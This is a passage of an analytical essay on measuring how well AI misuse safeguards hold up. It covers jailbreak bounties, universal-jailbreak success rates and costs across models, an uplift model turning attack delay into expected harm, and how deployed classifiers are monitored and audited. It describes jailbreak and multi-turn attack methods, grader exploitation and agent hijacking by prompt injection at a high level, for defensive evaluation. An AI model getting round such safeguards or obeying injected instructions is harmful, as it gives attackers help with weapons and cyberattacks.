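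In other ways, access makes the test less realistic. Participants must get approval and sign a non-disclosure agreement, which keeps out many skilled attackers who don't want to deal with the company. They may work only on the eight questions. Participants can also count as "active" after little effort, since the 2025 definition required only 15 queries. A hundred active participants might therefore spend thousands of hours a month on attacks, or very few.

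Finally, participants work toward whatever the grader rewards. Sharma and colleagues found that the highest-scoring reports in 2025 had mostly exploited weaknesses in the automated grading instead of defeating the classifiers. They believed that many of these answers were much less useful than their scores implied, so the test overstated the danger. But the payment threshold gave participants no reason to continue once they had half the detail an unguarded model would give, and some might have got further if they had been paid for more.

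### Times and costs from outside testers

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from UK AISI, a government institute, covers models released up to October 2025 and gives the institute's latest published times for defeating safeguards. It compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known universal jailbreak for biological requests on the earlier system, but had to spend over seven hours developing a new method for the later one.

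That is a roughly fortyfold increase, and UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. Still, seven hours is a single working day. The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, and the jailbroken systems' answers were almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. It also found that safeguards had improved much less outside biology and on models whose weights anyone can download. More capable models weren't noticeably harder to attack, and the difficulty depended mainly on how much effort the developer had put into its defences.

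Developers publish results in system cards, but these are hard to compare because each company chooses its own prompts and definition of success. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) separately tests static jailbreaks, which are fixed in advance, and attacks that run over several turns of conversation. Success rates can vary widely with the number of turns. In Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, a study of 15 models, single-turn attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 2.19% of cases and multi-turn attacks in 11.16%. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 2.74% and 24.68%, and for Google's Gemini 3 Pro the difference was more than 54 percentage points. Three Amazon models resisted multi-turn attacks better than single-turn ones. A company that reported only one of these figures could therefore seem much better or worse than a competitor that reported the other.

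In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI, an organisation that tests AI safeguards, avoided this problem by attacking models from four companies in the same way. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, they tried 1,000 random combinations of widely available jailbreak techniques on each model, plus 500 expert-guided combinations. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one of five fields, which included biological weapons and cyberattacks.

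| Model | Developer | Universal jailbreaks, random search (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided (of 500) | Cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | 0 | none found |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 | none found |

OpenAI's model therefore did much better than Google's on equal terms. For the two models that withstood the attacks, FAR.AI calculated a statistical lower bound on the cost of defeating the safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives this bound as an estimated $14,000. Timm and colleagues describe the test as a minimum standard, not a guarantee of security. They left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, and they found no successful attack on Fable 5, although Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s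 Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) had reported a jailbreak the month before.

The results for Google and xAI are more serious than any uncertainty about the other two companies, because Google and xAI both stopped claiming in 2025 that the biological risk was absent. In FAR.AI's tests, expert-guided attacks found ten universal jailbreaks in the biological field for Grok 4.3 and none for the newer Grok 4.5. In every other field, the number found for Grok 4.5 was at least comparable to the number for Grok 4.3. The argument that safeguards control the risk might therefore have become stronger for biology but not for chemical weapons.

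Another kind of test removes the safeguards one layer at a time. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the outside biosecurity group's tests of OpenAI's flagship model, using versions with different layers switched off. When OpenAI disabled the classifiers on an early version, the model rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening, although previous models had refused in the same situation. SecureBio reported the problem, and before the public release in November, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every such request.

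Versions with the full set of safeguards refused every time. A test of the finished product would therefore have found nothing wrong, even though only the classifiers were protecting it against these requests. Sharma and colleagues had also measured the layers separately, using a sample of the prompts from their bounty. Attacks succeeded about 16% of the time on a model with no safeguards, 14% with refusal training, 2% with a classifier on the inputs as well, and 0.5% with classifiers on both inputs and outputs. In that system, nearly all the protection came from the classifiers.

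### What a failed attack proves

Suppose that attempts are independent and each has the same chance *p* of success. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance is 5%, since any larger *p* would make *n* straight failures less likely than that. Solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 attempts with no successes, we can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 1%.

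This bound offers limited reassurance because it takes many failed attacks to show that a success rate is low. The invented example in the first section assumed that one attacker in a thousand got past the safeguards. To support that figure with failed attacks alone, a developer would need about 3,000 independent attackers, all of whom failed. A limit of one in ten thousand would require 30,000. The 2025 bounty had 183 active participants, so the bound was about 1.6%, even if they were a fair sample of real attackers.

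Counting queries instead of people gives a much smaller number. Nobody found a method that got answers to all eight questions in 198,000 queries against the final system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, so the upper bound is 0.0015% per query. At that rate, an attacker who sent 10,000 queries would have a 14% chance of success. Risk depends on the rate per attacker, which a developer can't calculate without knowing how many queries each attacker will send.

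The formula also assumes that the chance of success stays the same, which is closest to true for random sampling. FAR.AI tried 1,000 random combinations on Claude Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, so if it sampled the possibilities evenly, fewer than about 0.3% of them work. Because there were more than 100 million possible combinations, 300,000 or more could still work. An attacker who chose at random would need at least hundreds of tries, but attackers can use expertise to choose better combinations. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.8% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 46% of the expert-guided ones.

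Attackers learn from their failures, so their hundredth hour may be much more productive than their first. In the tests by Cunningham and colleagues, the only attack that covered all eight questions against the single-classifier design took 100 hours to find. If everyone had stopped after 50 hours, they would not have found it. Many short attempts are therefore a poor substitute for a few long ones, even when the total hours are the same.

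Attackers sharing their methods causes a larger error. Take 200 attackers who each have a 1% chance of finding a universal jailbreak. If they work separately, two succeed on average. If the first to succeed publishes the method and everyone else uses it, either all 200 get through or none do. The chance that at least one finds a jailbreak is 87%, so about 173 get through on average. Testers would measure a 1% success rate in both cases, but sharing makes the average number of successful attackers more than 80 times higher.

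Real sharing is less complete than this. A method that spreads widely is likely to reach the developer, who can then block it. Anthropic points out that a black-market seller would need every buyer to keep the method secret, even though any of them could claim the bounty. How much sharing adds to the danger therefore depends on how fast the developer notices and blocks a jailbreak, which an attack test before release can't measure.

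A failed attack shows that people with a certain level of skill, time and motivation could not find a method that met a certain standard. This is useful if the threat model describes similar people. The result is better used to set a rough minimum on the effort an attack requires than to estimate the probability that the safeguard will fail.

### Objections and replies

Real attackers may be better at breaking safeguards than the testers a company pays. The results support this worry: outside experts broke a system that had survived a bounty with more than half a million queries, and UK AISI broke everything it tested. Developers can reply that their threat model concerns novices, who would be much less skilled than most bounty participants, so a tester's failure despite expertise and feedback is good evidence that a novice working alone would fail too. But this reply doesn't cover novices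 who get the method from an expert. It also weakens over time, because some participants were already using other language models to develop their attacks in 2025, and such tools have since improved.

Another worry is that developers tune their safeguards to the test. Anthropic trains on what its bounty participants try. This is sensible, but if the same people later fail on the same questions, their failure may reflect the safeguard's training on those questions. Researchers can reduce the problem by testing on fresh material. Cunningham and colleagues ran their automated comparisons on attacks from people whose attempts had never gone into the training data. In one comparison, however, they chose how to weight two classifiers using the same data on which they reported the result. Equal weights did nearly as well, so this probably made little difference.

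Timm and colleagues adapted published techniques instead of copying them, because providers tend to block the exact prompts that circulate. This makes the test harder to pass by memorising examples. Their list of techniques is public, though, so a developer could still train against it and remain vulnerable to others. Testers can probably best prevent this by keeping some attacks private and changing them regularly.

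The objection that the questions are unrepresentative is harder to answer. Like capability tests, an open bounty has to use harmless stand-ins, and Sharma and colleagues chose questions that did not call for hazardous information. The results depended heavily on the question. Only four reports answered the most resistant one, while more than 30 answered the easiest. Eight or ten questions may easily miss a weak spot, and UK AISI found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues recommend using questions that attackers would need to have answered. A developer could ask a small, vetted team to try the sensitive ones and keep the harmless substitutes for the open bounty, but then far fewer people would test the questions that matter most.

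The remaining dispute is about partial answers. Each study's main result is that nobody found a universal jailbreak, but nine reports in the 2025 experiment contained answers to more than six of ten questions with at least half the detail, which could give someone real help. Sharma and colleagues reply that a non-expert needs reliable and detailed answers to nearly every question, because he can't tell which answers are wrong. Jailbreaks also tend to make the answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks to Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other.

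The size of that difference is a reason for caution, and Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers can find methods that do less damage. The reply also depends on the attacker being a novice. A trained chemist who is missing a single step may need only one answer and can check it himself. A bounty that pays most for universal jailbreaks provides little evidence about whether the safeguards would stop him.

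## From attack effort to an estimate of risk

A red team might report that a typical tester needed 60 hours to get a dangerous answer out of a guarded model. Whether that is long enough depends on how long attackers keep trying, how many answers they need and how much the answers help. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* uses an "uplift model" to determine which measurements of a safeguard should decide a release and what values would be good enough. The model, which Clymer and colleagues set out in full in their 2025 misuse safety case, converts the time that safeguards add to an attack into expected harm per year.

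### The inputs and the equations

| Symbol | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| a | Attempts per year | Experts on the threat |
| D | Expected damage if an attempt succeeds | Experts on the threat |
| f(t) | How attackers are distributed by the time *t* they will invest | Experts on the threat |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time *t* with no AI model | Experts on the threat |
| p_unguarded(t) | The same chance with a model that has no safeguards | Experts, using capability tests |
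| Q | Harmful requests a novice would make per day to an unguarded model | Experts, using capability tests |
| E(r) | Time needed to get *r* requests past the safeguards | Red team |

Attack tests supply only the last of these. The yearly risk without the model, and with the guarded model, is then:

> R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt
>
> R_guarded = a × D × ∫ p_guarded(t) f(t) dt
>
> uplift = R_guarded − R_none

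Each integral is an average chance of success, weighted by how many attackers persist for each length of time. As printed, the paper's first equation uses the unguarded curve instead of the no-AI curve. This must be a mistake, because the paper defines a separate curve for attackers without AI, and using the unguarded curve would give any working safeguard a negative uplift.

The remaining equation brings in the red team's result:

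> p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

An attacker who makes *r* requests at a rate of *Q* per day needs r/Q days with an unguarded model. Safeguards add E(r) days, after which the attacker has the same chance of success as with an unguarded model. Suppose a novice needs 90 answers and can use three a day, which takes 30 days without safeguards. If getting past the safeguards takes another 60 days, the novice is as far along on day 90 as they would have been on day 30 with an unguarded model. Under these assumptions, safeguards reduce risk only by making attackers lose patience and give up.

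### A worked example

The figures below are invented. Of all attackers, 60% persist for one month, 30% for three and 10% for six.

| Time invested | Share of attackers | Success, no AI | Success, unguarded model | Success, guarded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0 | 0.2% | 0 |
| 3 months | 30% | 0.1% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 6 months | 10% | 1% | 8% | 2% |
| Weighted average | | 0.13% | 1.52% | 0.26% |

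The unguarded model adds 1.39 percentage points to the average chance of success and the guarded one adds 0.13, so the safeguards remove about 91% of the uplift. That percentage doesn't depend on the number of attempts or the damage, since both cancel out. If attackers are more patient, with 20% persisting for six months and only 50% giving up after one month, the safeguards still remove 89%.

The absolute figures are much less stable. The same change in patience raises the guarded model's uplift from 0.13 to 0.23 points. With the first section's example of 200 attempts a year and 10,000 deaths per success, an uplift of 0.13 points adds 2,600 expected deaths a year, compared with 27,800 for the unguarded model. A developer could truthfully report that its safeguards remove nine tenths of the uplift even though the remaining risk is far above any threshold a government would accept.

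Clymer and colleagues require an absolute threshold, which the developer has to derive from the qualitative risk levels in its own policy. They suggest aiming for a risk comparable to that of a weaker model without safeguards. The safeguard argument then relies on an already accepted argument that the risk is absent in the weaker model, so any mistake in that argument carries over.

### How far the answer depends on the delay

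The guarded column corresponds to a delay of a month and a half before the first useful answer, plus half a month for each month's worth of answers. The next table varies only that delay, interpolating linearly between the known points on the unguarded curve.

| Delay caused by the safeguards | Average success | Uplift (percentage points) | Share of uplift removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.52% | 1.39 | 0 |
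| One working day in total | 1.49% | 1.36 | 2% |
| One working week in total | 1.38% | 1.25 | 10% |
| Half the original delay | 0.74% | 0.61 | 56% |
| Original delay | 0.26% | 0.13 | 91% |
| Twice the original delay | 0.13% | 0 | 100% |

Halving the delay more than quadruples the remaining uplift. UK AISI's expert needed roughly one working day to develop a universal jailbreak for the stronger of the two systems the institute compared. If a novice could obtain a similar method with a day's effort, the safeguards in this example would achieve almost nothing. A novice without help would take longer, but nobody knows how much longer.

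The equations need a correction for the last row. They give an average success of 0.065%, which is lower than without any AI, as if attackers kept trying to get past the safeguards when they would do better with a search engine. Real attackers can give up on the AI, so the developer should never let the guarded curve fall below the no-AI curve.

An average delay can also mislead. Suppose half the attackers find a jailbreak immediately and the other half face twice the original delay. The average is unchanged, but the safeguards remove only 50% of the uplift, because half the attackers have an unguarded model. Clymer and colleagues avoid this error by treating E(r) as a random variable and keeping a separate curve for each red-teamer. A developer who reports only the mean number of hours leaves out the variation between attackers, which is essential to estimating the risk.

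The red team's curves must also cover the months that attackers might spend, but few tests last that long. Participants in Anthropic's 2025 bounty averaged about 26 hours each, while six months of full-time work is around 1,000 hours, so the rest of the curve is extrapolated. Clymer and colleagues consider this extrapolation difficult enough that they recommend testing continuously after release.

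### When a safeguard suddenly fails

The calculation so far assumes that the safeguards are equally strong all year. Clymer and colleagues also simulate what happens if a universal jailbreak becomes available to everyone one day. Attempts begin at random times, so on that day some attackers are just starting and others are months in. Each attacker keeps the progress already made and continues at the pace of someone using an unguarded model.

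In the invented example, suppose an attacker who will persist for six months is halfway through when the jailbreak appears. Three months with the guarded model have given the attacker a 0.2% chance of success, the same as one month with an unguarded model. Three more months without effective safeguards bring the total to the equivalent of four unguarded months and raise the chance to 4%, compared with 2% had there been no jailbreak. If the developer restores the safeguards after one month and the attacker returns to the old pace, the chance after six months is about 2.7%.

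The risk therefore doesn't jump on the day the safeguards fail. It climbs as attackers make use of their new access, and levels off later. With the parameters that Clymer and colleagues chose, it takes three months to cross the threshold. Their hypothetical developer promises to correct a dangerous deployment within one month, so in that example the promise is good enough. The general condition is:

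> time to notice + time to correct < time until risk crosses the threshold

Under this condition, the safety argument can still hold after a safeguard fails completely, provided somebody notices and acts. The developer doesn't need a repair ready, because it can restrict access to the model until it finds one. Clymer and colleagues suggest rehearsing this response before release. But the one-month figure in their paper is arbitrary, and Anthropic admitted in February 2026 that some of its fixes had taken longer than it hoped. If the discoverers of a jailbreak keep it secret, the whole three months may pass before anyone else notices it. If the weights have been stolen or published, the developer can no longer restrict access to the model.

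The simulation makes three assumptions of its own: a model whose safeguards have failed behaves like an unguarded one, the jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers, and an attacker's rate of progress depends only on the progress so far and the model currently available. An attacker who can foresee the necessary questions could violate the third assumption by collecting every answer on the first day. The attacker in the example would then have the same 4% chance even if the developer fixed the fault that night, because the attacker would already have the answers. The number of useful answers someone can collect in a day may affect the safety of a one-month response more than anything the red team measures.

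### Harms that need few requests or few days

If one session with the model could cause serious harm, the risk would cross the threshold within hours of a jailbreak, and a month's response time would be useless. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their case is hard to make for such harms and leave fast threats as an open question.

The red team's evidence is also weaker when an attacker needs only a few answers. An occasional lucky success does little for an attacker who needs 90 answers, but if two are enough, the system's safety depends on the very beginning of the E(r) curve, where luck matters most and a partial jailbreak works as well as a universal one. Even a long average delay would not help much if a small share of attackers got through on the first afternoon.

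Some cyberattacks may already be of this kind. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collects results from a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to compromise. No model had completed all 32 steps before 2026, but two models released that April have. GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 trials, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 3 of 10 at first and 6 of 10 in a later evaluation. A simulated network is easier to compromise than a real one with defenders, but the model carries out the attack, so the attacker's patience hardly matters. Anterola and colleagues point out that at machine speed, the number of attacks may depend more on what the AI can do than on how many attackers there are.

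For such threats, a developer needs safeguards that act during the conversation, or it must decide in advance who gets access. Finding the jailbreak later still protects the next victim, but it can't be the main reason for thinking the system is safe.

### The six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model. They say that some are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. Some assumptions are easier to make conservative than others.

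One assumption is that nobody succeeds in less than two weeks, the minimum for an effort to count as an attempt. A developer could lower the limit, but would then have to estimate how many people make brief attempts, and there may be many. A related assumption is that attackers want a fixed number of answers per day and gain nothing from more. The developer is supposed to set that number at an upper bound for the whole project, but as the example of the stored answers shows, an attacker could get far more than that on their best day.

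The model also assumes a fixed number of attempts per year, spread evenly, but people may attempt more when success looks more likely. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates that if AI could coach people through laboratory work and attack planning, the share of science graduates without a doctorate who try to make a virus in a given year would double, from about 0.03 to 0.06 per million.

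Entering a higher number of attempts, *a*, doesn't make the risk estimate conservative, because *a* also multiplies the no-AI risk that gets subtracted. In the invented example, the risk per original attempt is 0.26 points with the AI and 0.13 without it, so the uplift is 0.13. Suppose the guarded model doubles the number of attempts. Doubling *a* throughout raises the uplift to 0.26 points per original attempt. But the extra attempts would not have happened without the AI, so only the with-AI risk should double, and the true uplift is (2 × 0.26) − 0.13 = 0.39 points. The developer has to use separate numbers of attempts for the two cases.

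Another assumption is that AI affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modeled nine kinds of cyberattack and let AI change the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage. No single factor dominated, and each of the four raised risk in at least some scenarios. If the same is true in biology, a model in which safeguards only add time to an attempt leaves out much of what safeguards need to prevent. A developer could partly compensate by entering the damage that an AI-assisted attack would do, again only on the side of the equation with AI.

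Clymer and colleagues assume that attempts are independent. If successes instead come in clusters, expected harm is the same as long as each attempt's estimated chance of success is correct. But sharing methods changes that chance. Curves measured on red-teamers who work alone will overstate E(r) for attackers who trade jailbreaks, so the red team needs access to the forums and black markets where attackers trade them.

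The easiest assumption to make conservative is that attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would to an unguarded model, but take longer. Real attackers would change tactics, but red team members can too. They may rephrase a request, break it up or start with the easiest requests, which gives them more freedom than a novice who needs particular answers at particular stages.

### Where the numbers come from

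Most of the inputs are expert judgements, but for biology two of the most important can now be compared with an experiment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. They worked alone, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, while the rest also had leading mid-2025 AI models with the safety classifiers off. The researchers recorded how many people had succeeded by each date, which is the form of evidence needed to estimate p_none and p_unguarded.

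Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the AI might have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. After the fact, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but that interval also includes no effect. The AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier on average, which is the kind of time saving the uplift model assumes.

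The invented example assumes a twentyfold difference after three months, far more than this trial supports. If AI multiplied success by only 1.4 at every duration, the unguarded model's uplift would be 0.05 points, less than half of what remained with the safeguards in the example. Uncertainty about how much the model helps a novice may therefore affect the risk estimate more than everything a red team learns about the safeguards. The trial doesn't establish how much current models would help, because they are much more capable than those it tested. It also supplied a fully equipped laboratory, and completing the tasks is only part of what an attack requires.

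In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results were known, including biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would succeed, about five times the real figure. Virologists were furthest off, with a median of 40%, and superforecasters were closest, at 16%. The groups were small, so this ranking is uncertain, but knowing virology clearly didn't guarantee good estimates of how novices would do.

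Experts have also been wrong in the opposite direction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, most participants thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Because experts underestimated AI on the test but overestimated its help in the laboratory, a developer can't correct their estimates by shifting them all up or all down.

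The institute also asked experts about safeguards. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With measures against jailbreaks, closed model weights and mandatory screening of DNA orders, the estimate fell to 0.4%, which removes almost nine tenths of the increase. But this reduction combines the effects of the developer's safeguards and the DNA screening law, so it can't be used as evidence for the safeguards alone.

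Greater laboratory skill also does not raise the risk proportionally. Parry and colleagues asked how forecasts of a major outbreak in 2028 would change if a future trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without. The median forecast rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold gain in laboratory success only about doubled the forecast risk. Attackers must also obtain materials and release the agent without being stopped, and better laboratory instructions help little with those steps.

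Structured methods can improve such judgements. In a *Delphi* study, experts give separate estimates, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends a version that doesn't force the experts to agree and includes steps to reduce overconfidence. Murray and colleagues used this approach with nine cybersecurity experts and found that the experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The uplift model multiplies by two such quantities, *a* and *D*.

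Developers can get estimates more cheaply from panels of AI models. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) reports that these panels were accurate on questions with known answers, and developers can rerun them whenever the evidence changes. The spread within a panel shows where disagreement is greatest but not how large it is. In the cyber study, simulated experts were more certain than the human ones and predicted less total risk. A developer who relied on them might therefore underestimate the risk and be too confident in the estimate.

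### Other models of the same risk

Righetti's model estimates yearly deaths by starting with the number of people who could make a virus and multiplying through six parameters. If AI crossed the two coaching thresholds and nobody added safeguards, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% (90% interval 0.02% to 1.4%) to 1.0% (0.15% to 13%). Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave similar medians, of 0.1% and 0.6%. The model estimates the harm from a dangerous capability without mitigation, so it could supply the starting point for an uplift model, but not the part that accounts for safeguards.

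Anterola and colleagues do include safeguards, as a single multiplier. They estimate the harm from open public access, then scale it by how exposed the model is under other conditions, such as access only for vetted customers. For cyberattacks with a model like Mythos Preview, they put the added harm under public access at $67.9 billion a year. Reducing that to below $1 billion would require cutting exposure to about 1.5% of the public level. Safeguards that removed 91% of the harm, as in the invented example, would leave about $6 billion a year.

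This is a useful target for an auditor, but it comes with no evidence that any real system meets it. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the multipliers themselves. They also counted no benefit from defenders using AI, which makes the total too high. A multiplier doesn't include time, so it can't show how quickly a developer must respond to a failure. The researchers considered the evidence on biology too limited to produce a number.

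*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) tests whether an extra safeguard around a biology assistant adds anything to the protections its provider already has. Two of the setups that used a Claude Opus model seemed good at separating acceptable requests from harmful ones. In both, the provider's own protections accounted for the result, and the added safeguard changed it by −4.3 and 0.0 points. The study doesn't claim to show any reduction in biological risk. A developer who credited the added safeguard with the whole system's performance would have entered a delay in the uplift model that the safeguard did not cause.

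### False precision and excessive caution

Clymer and colleagues call their model "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and argue that it is still better than none. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Readers can easily overlook these warnings once a figure such as 0.13 percentage points appears in a release document. The forecasters in the study by Parry and colleagues all had the same briefing, but before they discussed the trial, the middle half of their estimates of the outbreak risk ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

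The uplift model is useful because it shows which guess matters. Two experts who disagree about the total risk can find out whether they differ over the number of attackers or over how long a jailbreak takes to find, and a red team can investigate the second question. If every factor is a guess, though, multiplying them may add little to the estimate except an appearance of rigour. The alternative is to ask experts for the total risk directly, as the Forecasting Research Institute did. The model is also more trustworthy for comparisons, such as whether halving the delay matters more than halving the response time, than for declaring that a risk is below a threshold.

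People usually handle uncertainty by making each input pessimistic, which compounds the overestimate when the inputs are multiplied. A developer who triples each of six inputs to be safe overstates the result by a factor of 729. Clymer and colleagues worry that evaluations like this will be "crying wolf" and burden companies needlessly. Overestimates can also make releases less safe, because if the estimate exceeds the threshold every time and nothing happens, people will stop acting on it or find reasons to revise the threshold. It is probably better to enter realistic ranges for the inputs, calculate the range of the result, and decide openly how much of that range must lie below the threshold. Developers then apply the caution only once, and others can see and challenge it.

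## Records from deployed systems: did attacks get through, and was the safeguard running?

The attack times in an uplift model come from tests in which people are paid to attack a safeguard under set rules. Once the AI model is in use, the developer can also look for signs that real attackers have succeeded. But nobody knows how many real attackers tried, and a lack of successful attacks is reassuring only if the safeguard was running.

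### Nine months without a public jailbreak

Anthropic's February 2026 report covers the performance of its classifiers against chemical and biological misuse since May 2025. In that period, Anthropic had learned of no universal jailbreak that was publicly known, meaning easy to find by searching the internet for words like "jailbreak". Its bug bounty and outside red teams had privately found other universal jailbreaks, and Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent, though more slowly than it had hoped.

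Anthropic's forecast of a working public jailbreak on at most one day in every five to ten allows for 27 to 54 such days over those nine months, and the company knew of none. This clean record is weaker evidence if jailbreaks take longer to fix. Suppose jailbreaks appear at random and Anthropic blocks each one after ten days. Then 27 to 54 days correspond to about three to five jailbreaks, and the chance of seeing none is between 7% and 0.5%. If each one lasts thirty days, the same total corresponds to only one or two jailbreaks, and the chance of seeing none is between 41% and 17%.

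The record of successful attacks also depends on who looks for them. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, and Mowshowitz concluded from the August Risk Report that the institute is much better at finding new ones than Anthropic's other sources. A similarly skilled attacker who did not want to publish would not appear in this record.

Anthropic could search its own traffic for attackers using undisclosed jailbreaks. In 2025 it described a plan for offline monitoring, in which slower, more accurate classifiers check conversations afterwards to find jailbreaks in use. By February it had given this lower priority because it had not found the results actionable enough. The February evidence therefore comes mainly from jailbreaks that people reported or advertised, which an attacker using one would have had no reason to do.

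According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary from the security blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic is moving toward keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models, because a weapons project may consist of requests that each look harmless. It had caught several earlier attacks on customers only by comparing many requests over time. Some customers have arrangements under which Anthropic keeps no data, so it cannot review their conversations later.

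### What a search of black markets can show

Anthropic also pays threat intelligence companies to search the parts of the internet that ordinary search engines don't reach. They look for universal jailbreaks, markets where people sell them, and leaked API keys, the passwords that let software use a model. By February they had found no universal jailbreak in any private space. Anthropic said it was hard to tell whether none existed or the searchers had failed to get into the right places.

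Finding a jailbreak for sale gives the developer something definite to fix, but finding none is weak evidence that none is being sold unless the searchers were likely to spot one. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that somebody is selling a working jailbreak. If the searchers had a 90% chance of spotting such a sale, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 2%. If they had a 30% chance, the probability falls only to about 15%.

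A developer could measure the searchers' success rate. It could leak a harmless decoy key and see whether the searchers report it, or it could take the leaks it learned about in other ways and count how many the searchers had already found. Without an estimate of this rate, a search that finds nothing is hard to interpret.

A market search won't reveal someone who finds a jailbreak alone and tells nobody. In response to this threat, Anthropic argues that even extensive red teaming has found only a limited number of universal jailbreaks, most of which seem to make the model's answers much worse. It adds that many of them exploit overlapping weaknesses, so fixing a known method may also block some unknown ones. This is plausible, but it infers what undiscovered jailbreaks are like from the ones testers found.

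### Users whose requests skip the classifiers

The jailbreak record doesn't cover customers whom Anthropic exempts from the classifiers, because they don't need a jailbreak. For them, the safeguard is vetting. Since November 2025, Anthropic has granted exemptions at large organisations only to individual employees who can show a need, rather than to everyone there. It also assesses whether an organisation's activities could substantially increase the overall risk of harm, monitors how exempt customers use the models, and searches for their leaked keys.

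Anthropic considers it unlikely, "though not implausible", that an attacker would obtain or steal an exemption, and it expects to grant more of them. Even a small risk per account matters when there are many exempt accounts. If attackers gain control of one in 10,000 each year, then with 10,000 exempt accounts, one attacker a year gets an unguarded model on average, however good the classifiers are. A safeguard argument therefore needs a separate record for exempt accounts, such as how many attackers have stolen and how long the company took to notice.

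An attacker might also hijack an exempt customer's AI agent through prompt injection, by planting instructions in material that the agent reads. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic considers it extremely unlikely that this route would provide serious help with a bioweapon, partly because nobody is known to have built a significant operation that hijacks agents for free computing, which many people want. This argument also relies on the absence of known cases, but it is stronger than most such arguments because far more people want free computing than want a biological weapon. If reliable hijacking were easy, someone would probably have done it noticeably by now.

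### Design effectiveness and operating effectiveness

Financial auditors ask separately whether a control would work and whether it did work. Suppose a company requires two managers to sign every payment above $10,000. The rule has design effectiveness if requiring two signatures would stop a dishonest employee. It has operating effectiveness if two managers signed every such payment, in every office, throughout the year.

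Attack tests mostly provide evidence about a safeguard's design. When Anthropic's bounty participants fail to get past a classifier, that suggests the classifier works when it runs, but it doesn't show whether the classifier was running on a particular customer's traffic at a given time.

To test operation, auditors look for traces that the control left behind and repeat some of the work themselves. Asking the managers whether they followed the rule is not enough. The same methods apply to a classifier:

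| Test | Two signatures on payments | A classifier on a model |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Read the signed forms | Read the log of the classifier's decisions |
| Re-performance | Check the signatures again, independently | Run the classifier again on stored conversations and compare the decisions |
| Sampling over a period | Choose payments from every month and office | Choose conversations from every month and every route to the model |
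| Completeness | Compare the bank's list of payments with the company's own | Compare the number of answers the model gave with the number the classifier checked |

Auditors can calculate the sample size with the same arithmetic used for a run of failed attacks. If they choose 59 payments at random and find two signatures on all of them, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of payments lacked a signature. For an automated control, they may test only one example, because software with the same settings treats every payment alike. One test is enough only if they also check who can change the settings and whether anyone did. Testing a classifier with a few prompts through every route to the model is therefore more informative than testing it with a million prompts through one route.

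Auditors also treat a control that changes during the year as two controls and test each version. This matters for classifiers because developers keep adjusting them. Constantin reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that Anthropic reduced the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August to cut false alarms, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. A clean record from July is weak evidence about the looser version. Fewer blocked requests after August would not indicate that fewer people were asking for dangerous help.

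### Eleven months without the classifiers

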